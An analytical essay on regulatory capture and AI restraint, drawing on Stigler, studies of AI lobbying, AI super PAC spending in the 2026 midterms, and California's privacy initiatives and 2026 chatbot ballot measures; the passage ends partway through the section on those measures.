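# Designing AI restraint that resists industry capture

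## What regulatory capture is and how the AI industry lobbies

AI restraint means any binding rule that slows, conditions, limits or halts the development or release of AI systems. Examples include a legal duty to test a model before release and a ban on training models above a certain size. A company's voluntary promise does not count, because the company can drop it. Restraints delay companies' work and cost them money, so companies have strong reasons to seek weaker ones. They can argue against a bill, fund its opponents, help draft its exemptions and hire the officials who enforce it. If these efforts fail, they can seek repeal a few years later.

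Economists and political scientists call it regulatory capture when an industry steers its own regulation away from the public interest and towards the industry's interests. Reformers have tried several defences. Voters can pass a law through a ballot initiative, without the legislature's consent. A regulator can have an income that doesn't depend on a yearly vote in the legislature. A statute can contain a trigger, a measurable condition that compels a stated action as soon as it is met. A cooling-off period can stop officials from going straight to work for the companies they oversaw. A government can also bind itself to other governments by treaty. Each of these defences is based on some idea of how capture happens, and the most influential idea is more than fifty years old.

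### Stigler's argument

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the University of Chicago economist George Stigler argued that industries acquire regulation much as they acquire other useful things, and that as a rule it operates for their benefit. He considered this normal, whereas the usual view at the time was that governments regulate to protect the public from monopolies and other market failures, and that something has gone wrong when regulation serves the industry instead.

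A state can help an industry by paying it subsidies, keeping out new competitors, hampering substitute products and fixing prices. Any of these may be worth a lot to a few companies while costing everyone else only a little each. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rule costs each of 100 million households $3 a year and gives the resulting $300 million to five companies in equal shares. Each company gains $60 million a year and could sensibly spend several million on lobbyists to keep the rule. Each household would save only $3 a year if the rule were repealed, which wouldn't justify even an afternoon spent reading the bill.

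Five companies can also organise more easily than a hundred million households. The companies can meet in one room, split the expense and notice if one of them shirks, while each household does best by letting the others do the work. The economist Mancur Olson had described this problem six years earlier in *The Logic of Collective Action*. Elections do little to correct it, because a citizen votes every few years on a candidate's whole bundle of positions and almost never on the rule in question. Politicians need votes and money, and an organised industry can supply some of both. A legislator who grants the rule gains the industry's support and loses, at most, the few voters who noticed.

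Stigler tested this on the weight limits that US states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking short-distance freight from the railways. If states cared only about their roads, road quality should explain the limits, but it explained only part of them. States where farmers owned many trucks allowed heavier ones, as did states where the railways hauled freight over long distances and had less to fear from trucks.

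In Stigler's cases the industry usually wanted regulation to keep out rivals, but the same reasoning applies to an industry that wants none. The public tends to lose when the burden is spread thinly. When it falls on a few identifiable people, they organise too. People who live near data centres, for example, know they are affected. Stan reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026) that voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November 2026. The dangers that most AI restraints address are uncertain, partly in the future, and spread thinly across everyone. On Stigler's account, that leaves the public in the worst position to fight an organised industry.

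### When the word applies

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist, and David Moss, a scholar of economic policy, edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013) partly because they thought people used the word "capture" too freely. They distinguish strong capture from weak capture. Under strong capture, the industry has bent regulation so far that the public would be better off with no regulation or a wholly new policy, which is a reason to abolish or replace the agency. Under weak capture, the industry has made regulation worse than it should be, but the public is still better off with it than without it, which is a reason to repair the agency.

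They also want anyone who alleges capture to state a view of the public interest that others can contest, show that policy moved away from it and towards what the industry wanted, and show that the industry intended this shift and acted in ways that plausibly caused a good part of it. A weak rule that suits a company proves none of this by itself.

This strictness is needed because the same weak rule can come about in several ways. Suppose a regulator raises a threshold for training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, so that fewer models fall under a safety rule. Outsiders can see only that the threshold rose, which could have any of four explanations. Developers may have shown, correctly, that the old threshold would catch harmless university projects, in which case honest persuasion improved the rule. Officials may have misread the technical evidence on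 their own, which is incompetence. The agency may have only four engineers and have picked a threshold they could enforce. The change is capture only if developers pushed for a threshold that served them at the public's expense, and got it.

In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) define capture much as Carpenter does, as a policy outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence through particular mechanisms. They stress that some industry participation is inevitable and desirable, since companies know things about AI that officials need to learn. But they also count an agency's lack of money to enforce its rules as a possible outcome of capture. So a staff shortage can result from capture even if every official in the agency is honest, for example when a legislature cuts the agency's budget because the industry asked it to.

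In AI, the public interest is the hardest part of regulatory capture to define. The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed named 14 distinct goals for regulating general-purpose AI. Preventing harm came up in 15 of 17 interviews, but the goals also included innovation, competitiveness and legal certainty. Someone who believes that faster AI progress will save lives will see weakening a restraint as a public service. Anyone who alleges that industry captured a restraint therefore has to argue first that the restraint served the public interest.

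### Channels of influence on AI policy

In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues interviewed congressional staff, academics, think-tank researchers and a few European specialists, and invited nobody who was then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. Each interview was anonymous and lasted 40 to 60 minutes. The interviewers showed each person a table of ways industries influence policy and asked what was missing and which ways mattered most for AI.

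Agenda-setting, or influence over which problems policymakers discuss and in what terms, came up most often, in 15 of the 17 interviews. Interviewees described companies warning that regulation would mean losing a race with China, or steering attention away from the developer who built a model and toward the customers who deploy it. Several saw companies' voluntary safety policies as a draft of the eventual law, though Wei and colleagues add that such agenda-setting is not always harmful. Advocacy, which covers ordinary lobbying as well as private dinners and briefings, came up in 13 interviews. Academic capture, in which companies fund researchers and control the computing power they need, came up in 10. Information management, the selective release or withholding of facts about AI systems, came up in nine. In the published abstract, Wei and colleagues add two channels that came up in seven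 interviews each, influence through the media and officials' deference to people of high technical or social standing.

The experts interviewed rarely mentioned other channels. Four thought donations and gifts were important, one mentioned procedural obstruction, one mentioned flooding officials with comments, and nobody reported private threats. They disagreed about the revolving door, the movement of staff between government and industry. Some said it was pervasive in Congress, while others said it was not yet a major issue.

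These are opinions from 17 interviews, and the prepared table may have nudged people towards its entries. The counts also measure how many experts thought of a channel, not how much it influenced policy. On lobbying, Wei and colleagues cite harder figures that are consistent with the interviews. Other researchers found that industry organisations had hired 85% of the Washington lobbyists working on AI in 2023, and that the total number of these lobbyists had risen 120% in a year. Even so, most interviewees did not think that industry had captured US AI policy. There was little to capture, since neither the United States nor the European Union was enforcing any rules on general-purpose AI at the time.

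Birhane, Angius and colleagues took a much more alarmed tone two years later in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, a paper for a June 2026 conference. They sorted the methods into 27 mechanisms under five headings, checked the scheme on 25 articles, then applied it to 75 Reuters news stories. They found 249 instances in the 100 texts. The most common headings were influence over discourse and knowledge, which agrees well with the interviews, and "elusion of law", their term for violations or contentious readings of antitrust, privacy, copyright and labour law. The most common justifications were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that the national interest forbids it.

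Birhane and colleagues call the situation an emergency, but their method cannot establish that, and they acknowledge that they do not measure how much capture occurs. Their evidence comes from news stories, and reporters are more likely to cover lawsuits and speeches than a quiet edit to a draft standard. The heading on elusion of law also stretches the concept of capture. A company that breaks a privacy law has not changed the law, and by Carpenter and Moss's tests the case would count only if the company had also got the regulator to ignore the violation. The study does show how regularly the same few arguments accompany attempts to weaken AI rules.

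### AI money in the 2026 midterms

One of the experts in early 2024 thought that donations were not yet a dominant channel but would probably become one. Spending in the 2026 midterm elections supports that forecast. AI super PACs, which may spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates, spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to White (2026) in *A crypto and AI money guide to election night*. They spent $50.2 million of that to benefit Democrats and $28.8 million to benefit Republicans. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI developers, executives and investors had given over $180 million to the industry's super PACs and to affiliated groups that keep their donors secret.

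The method came from the cryptocurrency industry. According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), the donors build up a huge fund, use it to punish candidates who favour regulation they oppose, and give to actual or potential allies in both parties.

The larger network, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna gave another $25 million between them, according to election filings reported in Sataua's *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (2026). The network wants light regulation and a single national standard that would override stricter state laws. The *Leading the Future* page of White's spending tracker at Citation Needed lists $80.8 million raised and $37.6 million spent in 50 races.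 The network itself had claimed more than $140 million in April, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Some of the difference may be money held by Build American AI, an affiliated nonprofit that doesn't have to name its donors.

Its rival, Public First, campaigns for stronger safeguards, and AI money pays for much of that too. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gave $40 million in two gifts to the group's central nonprofit, Public First Action. Anthropic (2026) says that money cannot be used to influence any candidate's election, but the condition does not apply to its employees' own donations. Sledge reports a $1 million gift from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Transformer, a publication on AI policy, lists six donations from Anthropic employees to the Public First super PAC that total $3.15 million. Even the restricted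 gifts help a little with elections, because they pay for the nonprofit's education work and so free other donors' money for campaigning. Those other donors are often hard to identify, and Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* criticises the safety side for this. The same piece notes that the Brockmans give in a personal capacity, which lets OpenAI say it is staying out of the midterms.

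The two networks backed opposing sides in June, in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. One candidate, state legislator Alex Bores, had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's law on safety plans and incident reports at large AI developers. Sataua reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores and that Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Sledge gives a slightly lower combined total of $21.3 million. Bores lost the primary, which drew over $40 million in outside money and became the most expensive House primary of the cycle.

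The New York result does not look bought, because the side that spent nearly twice as much lost, and the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. If Leading the Future's spending achieved anything there, it probably warned other legislators about what they may face if they sponsor an AI bill. Election results cannot show whether the warning worked, because a bill that legislators are afraid to introduce leaves no record.

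Both networks then did rather badly in November. The table lists the close races in which one of them spent money, according to Sataua or White, in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (2026).

| Race | Favoured candidate | Network and spending | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Darline Graham (R) | Leading the Future, $4.8 million | Lost |
| Montana, 1st district | Aaron Flint (R) | Leading the Future, $590,000 | Lost |
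| North Carolina, 1st district | Laurie Buckhout (R) | Leading the Future, $509,000, in the primary | Lost |
| Florida, 25th district | Jared Moskowitz (D) | Leading the Future, $260,000 | Won |
| Florida, 25th district | Scott Singer (R) | Public First, $857,000 | Lost |
| Alabama, 2nd district | Rhett Marques (R) | Public First, $960,000, in the primary | Lost |
| Colorado, 8th district | Manny Rutinel (D) | Public First, $600,000 against the opponent | Won |
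| Nebraska, Senate | Pete Ricketts (R) | Public First, $274,000 | Won |

AI money itself became a campaign issue in South Carolina, where Annie Andrews, who won, called her opponent "Data Center Darline". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Leading the Future put most of its general election money into safe seats, where a donor cannot change the result but can earn some gratitude. In The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026), Sledge suggests that the aim may be to gain a few allies in Congress, because a few members who can stop regulation are sometimes as useful as members who can pass laws. This seems the better explanation of the spending, since the industry mostly wants Congress to leave it alone. If so, nobody can judge whether the spending worked until AI bills come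 up for a vote. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, the midterms provide ample evidence of intent and action, but none yet of a shift in policy.

### Whether large AI companies want to be regulated

The biggest AI companies may want regulation, because it hurts their smaller rivals more. This suspicion is older than the one that companies oppose restraint, and it is closer to Stigler's own examples. The economist Bruce Yandle illustrated it in 1983 with laws that closed liquor shops on Sundays in the American South. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, which gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for them. Bootleggers supported them because they profited from selling liquor while the shops were closed.

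In the AI version, safety campaigners are the Baptists and the leading developers are the bootleggers. Licences, audits and incident reports cost roughly the same whether a company has ten customers or ten million, so a large company can easily afford requirements that may put a start-up out of business. Anthropic faces this charge most often, as the main funder of a network that lobbies for safeguards, and Citation Needed's *Public First* records the accusation.

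Companies can use regulation against competitors, but the evidence that this drives AI policy is thin. Only three of the interviewees in the study by Wei and colleagues mentioned it, and one of those three thought barriers to entry hardly matter when a single training run costs a billion dollars. Most interviewees feared rules that were too weak, or no rules. A more modest version of the theory, from a former congressional staffer, seems more plausible. Large companies may like a law that requires what they already do, because it costs them nothing and obliges competitors to match it. The 2026 spending also fits the theory poorly. If leading developers expected to profit from restraint, it would be odd for OpenAI's president to be among the biggest donors to the campaign against it. Accusing others of capture can also be a form of lobbying. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of companies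 that make the accusation when it suits them, and cite statements by Andreessen Horowitz among their examples.

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who advised the White House on AI in 2025, argues more generally against any central AI regulator. He says that groups have more to gain from influencing an agency when it controls more. Because AI is useful in nearly every trade, an agency that licensed it would hold power over much of the economy. Large developers would try to capture that power, and so would politicians and professions that fear replacement. Ball instead proposes private governance, in which government-authorised bodies would set and check standards, and developers who joined would get some protection from lawsuits.

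Ball is right that capture gets more attractive as an agency's power grows, but this doesn't show that private oversight or existing law would avoid industry influence. Private bodies that compete for developers' business have a reason to be lenient, and Wei's interviewees raised this worry about AI auditors. Leaving AI to existing law does not take the industry out of politics either, as $79 million of election spending suggests. Ball's point supports the narrower conclusions that a restraint should give officials no more discretion than it needs, and that a rule which applies only to the largest developers is harder to use to keep small ones out of the market.

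### Where an industry can act, and which design answers it

A restraint is exposed at five points in its life, and no single design covers them all.

| Point | What the industry can do | Design that protects it |
|---|---|---|
| Passage | Lobby legislators, fund a bill's opponents | Ballot initiative |
| Funding | Press the legislature to cut the regulator's appropriation, the money it grants year by year | Fees, levies or other income outside the annual budget |
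| Rule-writing | Supply the data, the definitions and the exemptions | Statutory trigger; cooling-off period |
| Enforcement | Seek forbearance, hire the enforcers | Statutory trigger; cooling-off period |
| Repeal | Return for an amendment, a repeal or an overriding law | Amendment limit in a ballot initiative; international commitment |

Most of these protections have an obvious way around them. A ballot initiative avoids the legislature but exposes the proposal to an advertising campaign. A regulator funded by user fees, which companies pay for services such as the review of an application, no longer depends on politicians but may come to depend on the companies. A trigger removes discretion later on but moves the whole fight to the setting of its threshold. Nothing a US state writes into its own law protects that law from preemption, its displacement by federal law. None of the five protections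 does much about agenda-setting, the channel that experts named most often, because an industry that has persuaded everyone that a restraint is foolish doesn't need to capture it.

How well a design resists capture can therefore be judged from its history, using three tests. The first is whether it became law. Many clever designs never did, and if the industry stopped them, that counts against them too. The second is whether it survived with its budget and main provisions intact, though survival shows resistance only if companies fought the rule. The third is whether it changed what companies did, compared with what they would have done anyway, since a law can stand untouched for decades because companies lose nothing by complying.

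## California's privacy initiatives, 2018 to 2025

Ballot initiatives have shaped California's consumer privacy law twice. In 2018 a wealthy sponsor withdrew his ballot measure in exchange for a bill. In 2020 he put a second measure before voters, which included protections against later weakening. Many of the companies that opposed him now develop AI. The second measure also led to state rules on automated decisions, though business groups succeeded in narrowing them.

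### How an initiative becomes law

Anyone can propose a statute in California by collecting enough signatures from registered voters. The California Secretary of State's *Ballot Measures Defined* gives the requirement as 5% of the votes cast in the last election for governor. That was 546,651 signatures for the 2026 cycle, according to the Secretary of State's *Statewide Ballot Initiative Guide*, but about 366,000 in 2018, because few people had voted in 2014. A measure must qualify at least 131 days before the election, and it passes with a majority of the votes cast on it.

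Sponsors can withdraw a measure until the state certifies it for the ballot. A 2014 law extended the deadline to let them bargain with legislators after collecting their signatures. Under Public.Law's *Elections Code section 9604*, a sponsor can now also make the withdrawal depend on one named bill becoming law, and the withdrawal lapses if anyone amends the bill after the sponsor files the notice. Of the 26 states with citizen-initiated measures, only four let sponsors withdraw one that has qualified, according to Ballotpedia's *States where qualified ballot initiatives can be withdrawn*.

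Initiatives are attractive as a defence against capture mainly because they can be made hard to change after the vote. The state constitution, reproduced in Justia's *California Constitution*, forbids the legislature to amend or repeal an initiative statute without voter approval unless the initiative permits it. The sponsor therefore decides how hard the law will be to change. Legislators can't get around the restriction by passing a separate law on the same matter, because any statute that operates within an initiative's scope counts as an amendment, as the legal site SCOCAblog's *The Blattner doctrine* explains.

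California is unusually strict about legislative changes to voter initiatives. The fact-checking site Gigafact counts 11 states, out of 21 with initiative statutes, where the legislature can amend or repeal them at any time. Gigafact also describes one of California's most restrictive amendment limits, the seven-eighths legislative majority needed to amend Proposition 22 of 2020. That measure let ride-hailing and delivery apps treat their drivers as independent contractors.

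### The bill that stalled in 2017

In 2017 Congress repealed federal privacy rules for internet providers. Edwin Chau, a Democrat in the California Assembly, tried to restore them in the state with a bill, AB 375. It would have required providers to get a customer's permission before making money from browsing history, precise location, or health and financial information.

AT&T, Verizon and Comcast opposed the bill. Google and Facebook joined them through a trade group, the Internet Association, although the bill did not regulate their core business. According to the digital rights group EFF, which campaigned for the bill, lobbyists gave senators unsigned papers in the last days of the session. The papers warned that providers would be unable to report terrorist threats to the police, even though the bill allowed any disclosure that other laws authorised. EFF also described an advertisement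 that warned of endless pop-ups. The news site CalMatters also reported that legislators killed the bill under pressure from the technology lobby.

The Senate shelved the bill on 16 September 2017, according to the voting history in LegiScan's *CA AB375*. A day earlier, senators voted 24 to 11 to pull it out of committee, so it may well have had a majority. The Senate held no final vote that year, so no senator had to cast one against the bill.

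### Mactaggart's measure and the substitute

Alastair Mactaggart, a San Francisco property developer, spent about $3 million of his own money on a privacy initiative for the November 2018 ballot. More than 629,000 people signed the petition. Ballotpedia, in *California Proposition 24, Consumer Personal Information Law and Agency Initiative (2020)*, puts the cost of collecting the signatures at $1.63 million.

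The measure would have let Californians find out what personal information a company collected about them and forbid the company to sell it. Companies were more worried about how people could enforce these rights. People who sued over privacy violations in California normally had to prove they had suffered harm, such as a financial loss, and it is hard to put a price on having your browsing history sold. The initiative would have removed that requirement. *A.G. File No. 2017-039* (2017), by the state's nonpartisan Legislative Analyst's Office, explains that a consumer could have claimed at least $1,000 for each violation, and up to $3,000 if the company had acted knowingly, or more if the actual damage was greater. If a company sold the data of a million customers who had opted out, it would have owed them at least $1 billion. If the attorney general declined to act, a whistleblower could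 have sued instead.

Google, Facebook, AT&T, Microsoft, Amazon and Verizon each gave six-figure sums to a fund to defeat California's privacy initiative, according to The Intercept's *Google and Facebook Are Quietly Fighting California’s Privacy Rights Initiative, Emails Reveal* (2018). The companies had reason to avoid a vote, since a full campaign might have cost over $100 million. California also requires political advertisements to name their largest donors, which was awkward for consumer brands campaigning against privacy. Facebook had publicly dropped its opposition in April, after the Cambridge Analytica scandal over misuse of its users' data, but its lobbyist still joined calls in June about how to undermine the measure.

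On 21 June 2018, a week before the withdrawal deadline, legislators revived the shelved bill AB 375 and began to rewrite it as a substitute for the initiative. Lobbyists asked for a narrower definition of personal information, protection for arbitration clauses and no compulsory opt-out button. Lobbyists had little time, because another state rule requires a bill to be public for 72 hours before its final vote, so the text had to be finished by Monday to pass on Thursday 28 June. That Thursday, the bill passed the Senate by 36 votes to 0 and the Assembly by 73 to 0. The governor, Jerry Brown, signed it less than two hours later, as reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Negotiating and name-calling as California lawmakers head off ballot battles*. Mactaggart withdrew his measure the same day.

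He gave up most of the right to sue. The new law, the California Consumer Privacy Act, let consumers sue only over certain data breaches, for $100 to $750 each or their actual damages, whichever was greater. The attorney general would enforce everything else, and a company could escape penalties by fixing a violation within 30 days of being notified. The million customers in the example above could no longer bring a claim. The initiative would also have banned companies from charging people more for opting out, but the act allowed a price difference related to the value of the person's data.

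The act went further than Mactaggart's initiative on some points. It added a right to have personal information deleted, and it applied to companies with revenue above $25 million, while the initiative had set the threshold at $50 million. According to the National Law Review, Mactaggart said that the act gave more protection in some areas and less in others. This seems a fair description of the act's rights, but it is too favorable a description of its enforcement.

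The technology lobby disliked the act but wanted it to pass. Sarah Boot, a lobbyist for the California Chamber of Commerce, told senators that if voters passed the initiative, the legislature would be "virtually unable to amend the law in the future". The initiative required a 70% vote in each house for any amendment. MediaPost's *Tech Companies Won't Fight California Privacy Proposal* reported that the Internet Association promised not to obstruct the bill because it would prevent something worse. The act wouldn't take effect until January 2020, which left a full legislative session to change it.

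The unanimous vote is little evidence of how willing legislators were to defy the industry, which had told them to go ahead. Still, without the ballot threat, it is hard to explain why a legislature that had dropped a narrower privacy bill nine months earlier passed a much broader one in a week.

### The soda tax deal of the same week

The soda industry used the same method to get what it wanted on the same Thursday. It had paid to qualify an initiative, formally sponsored by the California Business Roundtable, that would have required two-thirds of voters, instead of a simple majority, to approve any new local tax. CalMatters reports that the industry spent nearly $6 million, while the Los Angeles Times reports more than $7 million on signatures alone.

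The industry wanted to stop cities from taxing sugary drinks, but its measure threatened taxes of every kind, including those that pay for police and firefighters. Cities and public-sector unions were alarmed, and they had far more influence with the Democratic majority than soda companies did. The unions began to negotiate, and the resulting bill banned new local taxes on soda and other groceries until 2031. In return, the sponsors withdrew their measure. The public learned of the deal four days before it became law. Health groups, which had no part in the talks, were stunned. Brown called the initiative an "abomination" in his signing message.

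Paint manufacturers tried something similar that week and did less well. They had spent $6 million on a measure to free themselves from paying to clean up lead paint in old houses. They dropped it when legislators agreed to set aside several bills aimed at the industry.

Mactaggart admitted that the process gives rich people enormous leverage. He argued that someone needs such leverage when companies hold strong influence over the legislature, and the fate of the 2017 bill is good evidence for him. But most industries can spend a few million dollars far more easily than most campaigners can. AI super PACs spent enough on the 2026 midterms to pay for many signature drives. An AI company could use the soda industry's method to pressure legislators into passing a weaker safety law, and its measure wouldn't need to be popular with voters as long as legislators feared it enough.

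### Attempts to weaken the act in 2019

Lobbying resumed within days of the act's passage, when the Internet Association called on policymakers to "correct" it (Fortune, 2018). The California Chamber of Commerce listed among its victories for 2018 a follow-up bill that delayed enforcement and clarified the limits of the right to sue (CalChamber, 2019).

In 2019, industry groups backed several bills that would have weakened the act more. SB 753 would have exempted targeted advertising, AB 1416 would have widened the exemptions for government and fraud detection, and AB 873 would have narrowed the definition of personal information, on which every right in the act depends. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 873* (2019) explains that the bill would have excluded information that was merely "capable of being associated with" a particular consumer, as well as information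 that could be linked only to a household. Advertisers often track a device without knowing its owner's name, so the change could have removed a great deal of data from the act's protection.

The worst of these bills failed. Courthouse News' *Efforts to Gut Consumer Privacy Act Largely Fail* reports that AB 1416's author withdrew it before a long hearing in July. The Senate Judiciary Committee blocked other attempts to weaken the act. In September, consumer groups said in Consumer Reports' *Privacy groups praise CA legislators for upholding privacy law against industry pressure* that the act was largely intact. Efforts to strengthen the act also failed. The Los Angeles Times' *Proposed 2020 ballot measure would tighten California data privacy law* (2019) reports that legislators rejected a bill that would have restored a broader right to sue.

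The act survived its most dangerous year with no limit on amendments, but its survival depended heavily on one committee, and the companies could try again every year with different legislators. Mactaggart expected them to win in the end because they had almost unlimited resources. In September 2019 he announced a second initiative, and this time he didn't intend to trade it for a bill. Senator Bob Hertzberg, who had helped negotiate the 2018 deal, agreed there was no reason to bargain.

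### What Proposition 24 changed

Voters approved Proposition 24, the California Privacy Rights Act, in November 2020 with 56% of the vote. Its full text is in the California Privacy Protection Agency's *The California Privacy Rights Act of 2020* (2020).

The amendment limit differs from the one in Mactaggart's first initiative. The legislature can amend the law by a simple majority, but only if the changes "are consistent with and further the purpose and intent of this act", which is to protect consumers' privacy. Legislators can therefore strengthen the law as easily as any other, but if they weaken it, a court can strike the amendment down. A high threshold like the seven-eighths in Proposition 22 blocks amendments that would strengthen a law as well as those that would weaken it. That suits an industry that wants to preserve an exemption, but it would be a poor choice for a law on a fast-moving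 technology, because legislators may need to tighten the law.

A purpose test is weak because people can argue about purposes. Somebody has to sue, and a judge has to decide whether the amendment helps or harms privacy. The statement of purpose also includes attention to the "impact on business and innovation", which any company's lawyer would quote. That argument should fail because the same passage rules out amendments that compromise or weaken privacy, but the case could perhaps take several years. The limit also binds only the state legislature, and federal law overrides the act wherever the two conflict.

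Proposition 24 also created a new regulator, the California Privacy Protection Agency, which can write rules, audit and investigate companies, and impose fines. The governor appoints two of its five board members, including the chair. The attorney general, the Senate Rules Committee and the speaker of the Assembly appoint one each. For a year after leaving, a board member may not work for any company that faced an enforcement case under the act during the member's term or in the five years before it. For two years, former members may not accept money to represent anyone before the agency.

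The act itself grants the agency $5 million for the first year and $10 million for each year after that, adjusted for the cost of living. To reduce this sum, the legislature would have to amend the act, and cutting a privacy regulator's funds would be difficult to present as furthering privacy. But the agency depends on the legislature for any funding above this minimum, and its work might cost more than $10 million a year, according to the state's official analysis, published by the California Secretary of State.

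The table compares the three versions of the law.

| | 2018 initiative (withdrawn) | 2018 act | Proposition 24 (2020) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumers can sue over | Any violation | Certain data breaches | Certain data breaches, including stolen email log-ins |
| Damages per violation or breach, unless actual damages are higher | $1,000 to $3,000 | $100 to $750 | $100 to $750 |
| Main enforcer | Consumers, attorney general, local prosecutors | Attorney general | New agency, attorney general |
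| Revenue that brings a company under the law | $50 million | $25 million | $25 million |
| Votes needed to amend | 70% of each house | Simple majority | Simple majority, only to further the act's purpose |

Mactaggart never recovered the broad right to sue, which is one reason some privacy advocates opposed Proposition 24. Ballotpedia lists the ACLU of California and the Consumer Federation of California among the opponents, along with Mary Stone Ross, who had worked with Mactaggart in 2018. The head of the Consumer Federation said the measure's 52 pages were full of concessions to Facebook and other platforms. Proposition 24 did exempt some companies by raising the threshold for coverage. The 2018 act applied to any business that handled the data of 50,000 consumers, households or devices a year, and the new threshold was 100,000 consumers or households. But the measure also ended companies'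 automatic right to escape a penalty by fixing the violation within 30 days.

The objections show a drawback of lawmaking by initiative. One person decided which compromises to make, and voters could only accept or reject the whole package. A limit on amendments then makes the sponsor's mistakes as hard to change as the rest of the law, unless correcting them would further the act's purpose.

### The rules on automated decisions

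Proposition 24 required rules that would let people learn about, and opt out of, companies' use of automated decision-making technology. The act didn't define this technology, so the agency had to decide how much software the rules would cover.

The first draft, published in November 2023, was broad, covering systems that made decisions and systems that only helped a person make one. A company would have had to notify people before using such a system on them, explain its logic if they asked, and often let them refuse. The right to refuse would have covered automated processing for important decisions, such as those on jobs, loans and housing, and some kinds of profiling at work, at school or in public places. The draft also raised two possible opt-outs for the board to discuss, one from profiling for behavioural advertising and another from the use of personal data to train these systems.

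The board voted 4 to 1 in November 2024 to begin formal rulemaking. Mactaggart, by then a board member, cast the vote against. The Chamber of Commerce and technology trade groups objected to the cost. A group of state legislators complained that the agency was making AI policy, which they considered their own job. In April 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom urged the agency in a letter to narrow the rules.

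That spring the board dropped the opt-outs for behavioural advertising, training and profiling in public places, and removed the references to artificial intelligence. It also narrowed the rules to technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making. The first draft would have covered software that ranks 500 job applicants for an employer, because it helps a manager choose. The final rules don't cover it if the manager understands the ranking, considers other relevant information and has the authority to overrule it. The agency's staff estimated that the changes would reduce the first-year cost of the automated decision rules from $834 million to $143 million, and that about 90% of the businesses originally covered would no longer have to comply. The board adopted the rules unanimously on 24 July 2025 and gave companies until January 2027 to comply with those on automated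 decisions.

Consumer groups thought the agency had given in to the companies and the governor by narrowing the rules as they had asked. Mactaggart thought the original draft went beyond what the statute authorised and that a court would strike it down, which might have left Californians with no rules at all. He had been saying so well before the governor's letter, and he had spent millions of dollars fighting the companies that benefited from the cuts, so it is difficult to see him as their agent.

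Mactaggart's argument is strongest on advertising. Proposition 24 lets people stop a company from selling or sharing their data, whereas the draft would also have restricted advertising based on data that a company had collected from its own customers and kept to itself. His argument is weaker on the definition, because the act calls for rules on automated decision-making "including profiling", which it defines broadly, and that wording does not limit the rules to software that works without a human. Some of the cuts were probably due to legal caution and others to pressure. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, policy clearly moved towards what the industry wanted, but nobody has shown how much of that movement the industry caused.

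Proposition 24's limit on amendments did not help the consumer groups, because it restricts the legislature, not the agency. A majority of the board can narrow a draft rule without asking whether the change furthers privacy as much as the original would have. Board members serve at the pleasure of the officials who appoint them, so the governor could replace two of the five at any time. No evidence has emerged that Newsom threatened to do so. Even so, the sponsor had shielded the statute and the budget from politicians but let them appoint and remove the people who write the rules.

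## AI measures proposed for California's 2026 ballot

Ballotpedia's *Five ballot initiatives filed in California to regulate artificial intelligence* lists five AI initiatives that sponsors filed in the last three months of 2025 for the state's November 2026 ballot. The children's advocacy group Common Sense Media and OpenAI filed competing measures on children's use of chatbots. Alexander Oldham, a private citizen, filed two that would have created state commissions to oversee AI companies. The fifth targeted OpenAI's conversion from a nonprofit. The chatbot measures had the most funding and shaped a law that the legislature passed in August 2026. Oldham's initiative for an AI Safety Commission proposed a far more ambitious restraint, but it lasted less than three months.

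### The bill that Newsom vetoed

The chatbot dispute began with AB 1064, a 2025 bill by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan that Common Sense Media sponsored. It covered companion chatbots, AI systems that answer in a human-like way and can keep up a relationship with a user over many conversations. General-purpose systems such as ChatGPT can meet this definition. Under the text in ETO AGORA's *CA AB 1064 September 2025 (Leading Ethical AI Development for Kids Act)* (2025), a company could offer a companion chatbot to a child only if the chatbot was "not foreseeably capable" of certain harmful behaviour, such as encouraging self-harm or violence.

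That standard is very demanding. A developer can train a model to refuse almost every request for advice on suicide, but a language model can still produce nearly any text. A company that has seen its model fail once in a million conversations can foresee that it will fail again.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in October 2025 because he thought it could "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of these products. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), he also promised to work with legislators on another bill the following year. He had just signed a milder bill, SB 243, which required companies to have a protocol for suicidal users and to remind minors every three hours that they were talking to a machine.

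Common Sense Media blamed the veto on a "relentless multimillion-dollar pressure campaign" in *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* (2025). KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot* notes that OpenAI's lobbyists had opposed the bill. But Newsom's objection is a fair reading of the bill's text, so the veto alone doesn't show that lobbying caused it.

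### Two rival measures and a merger

Common Sense Media filed its initiative on 22 October. It would have kept minors away from certain chatbots, banned smartphones during the school day and set damages for children harmed by chatbots or social media. The legislature could have amended it by a simple majority.

OpenAI filed its own measure on 5 December. It largely copied SB 243, which was already law, but required a two-thirds vote of the legislature for any amendment. Its main effect would therefore have been to make it much harder for legislators to regulate chatbots later.

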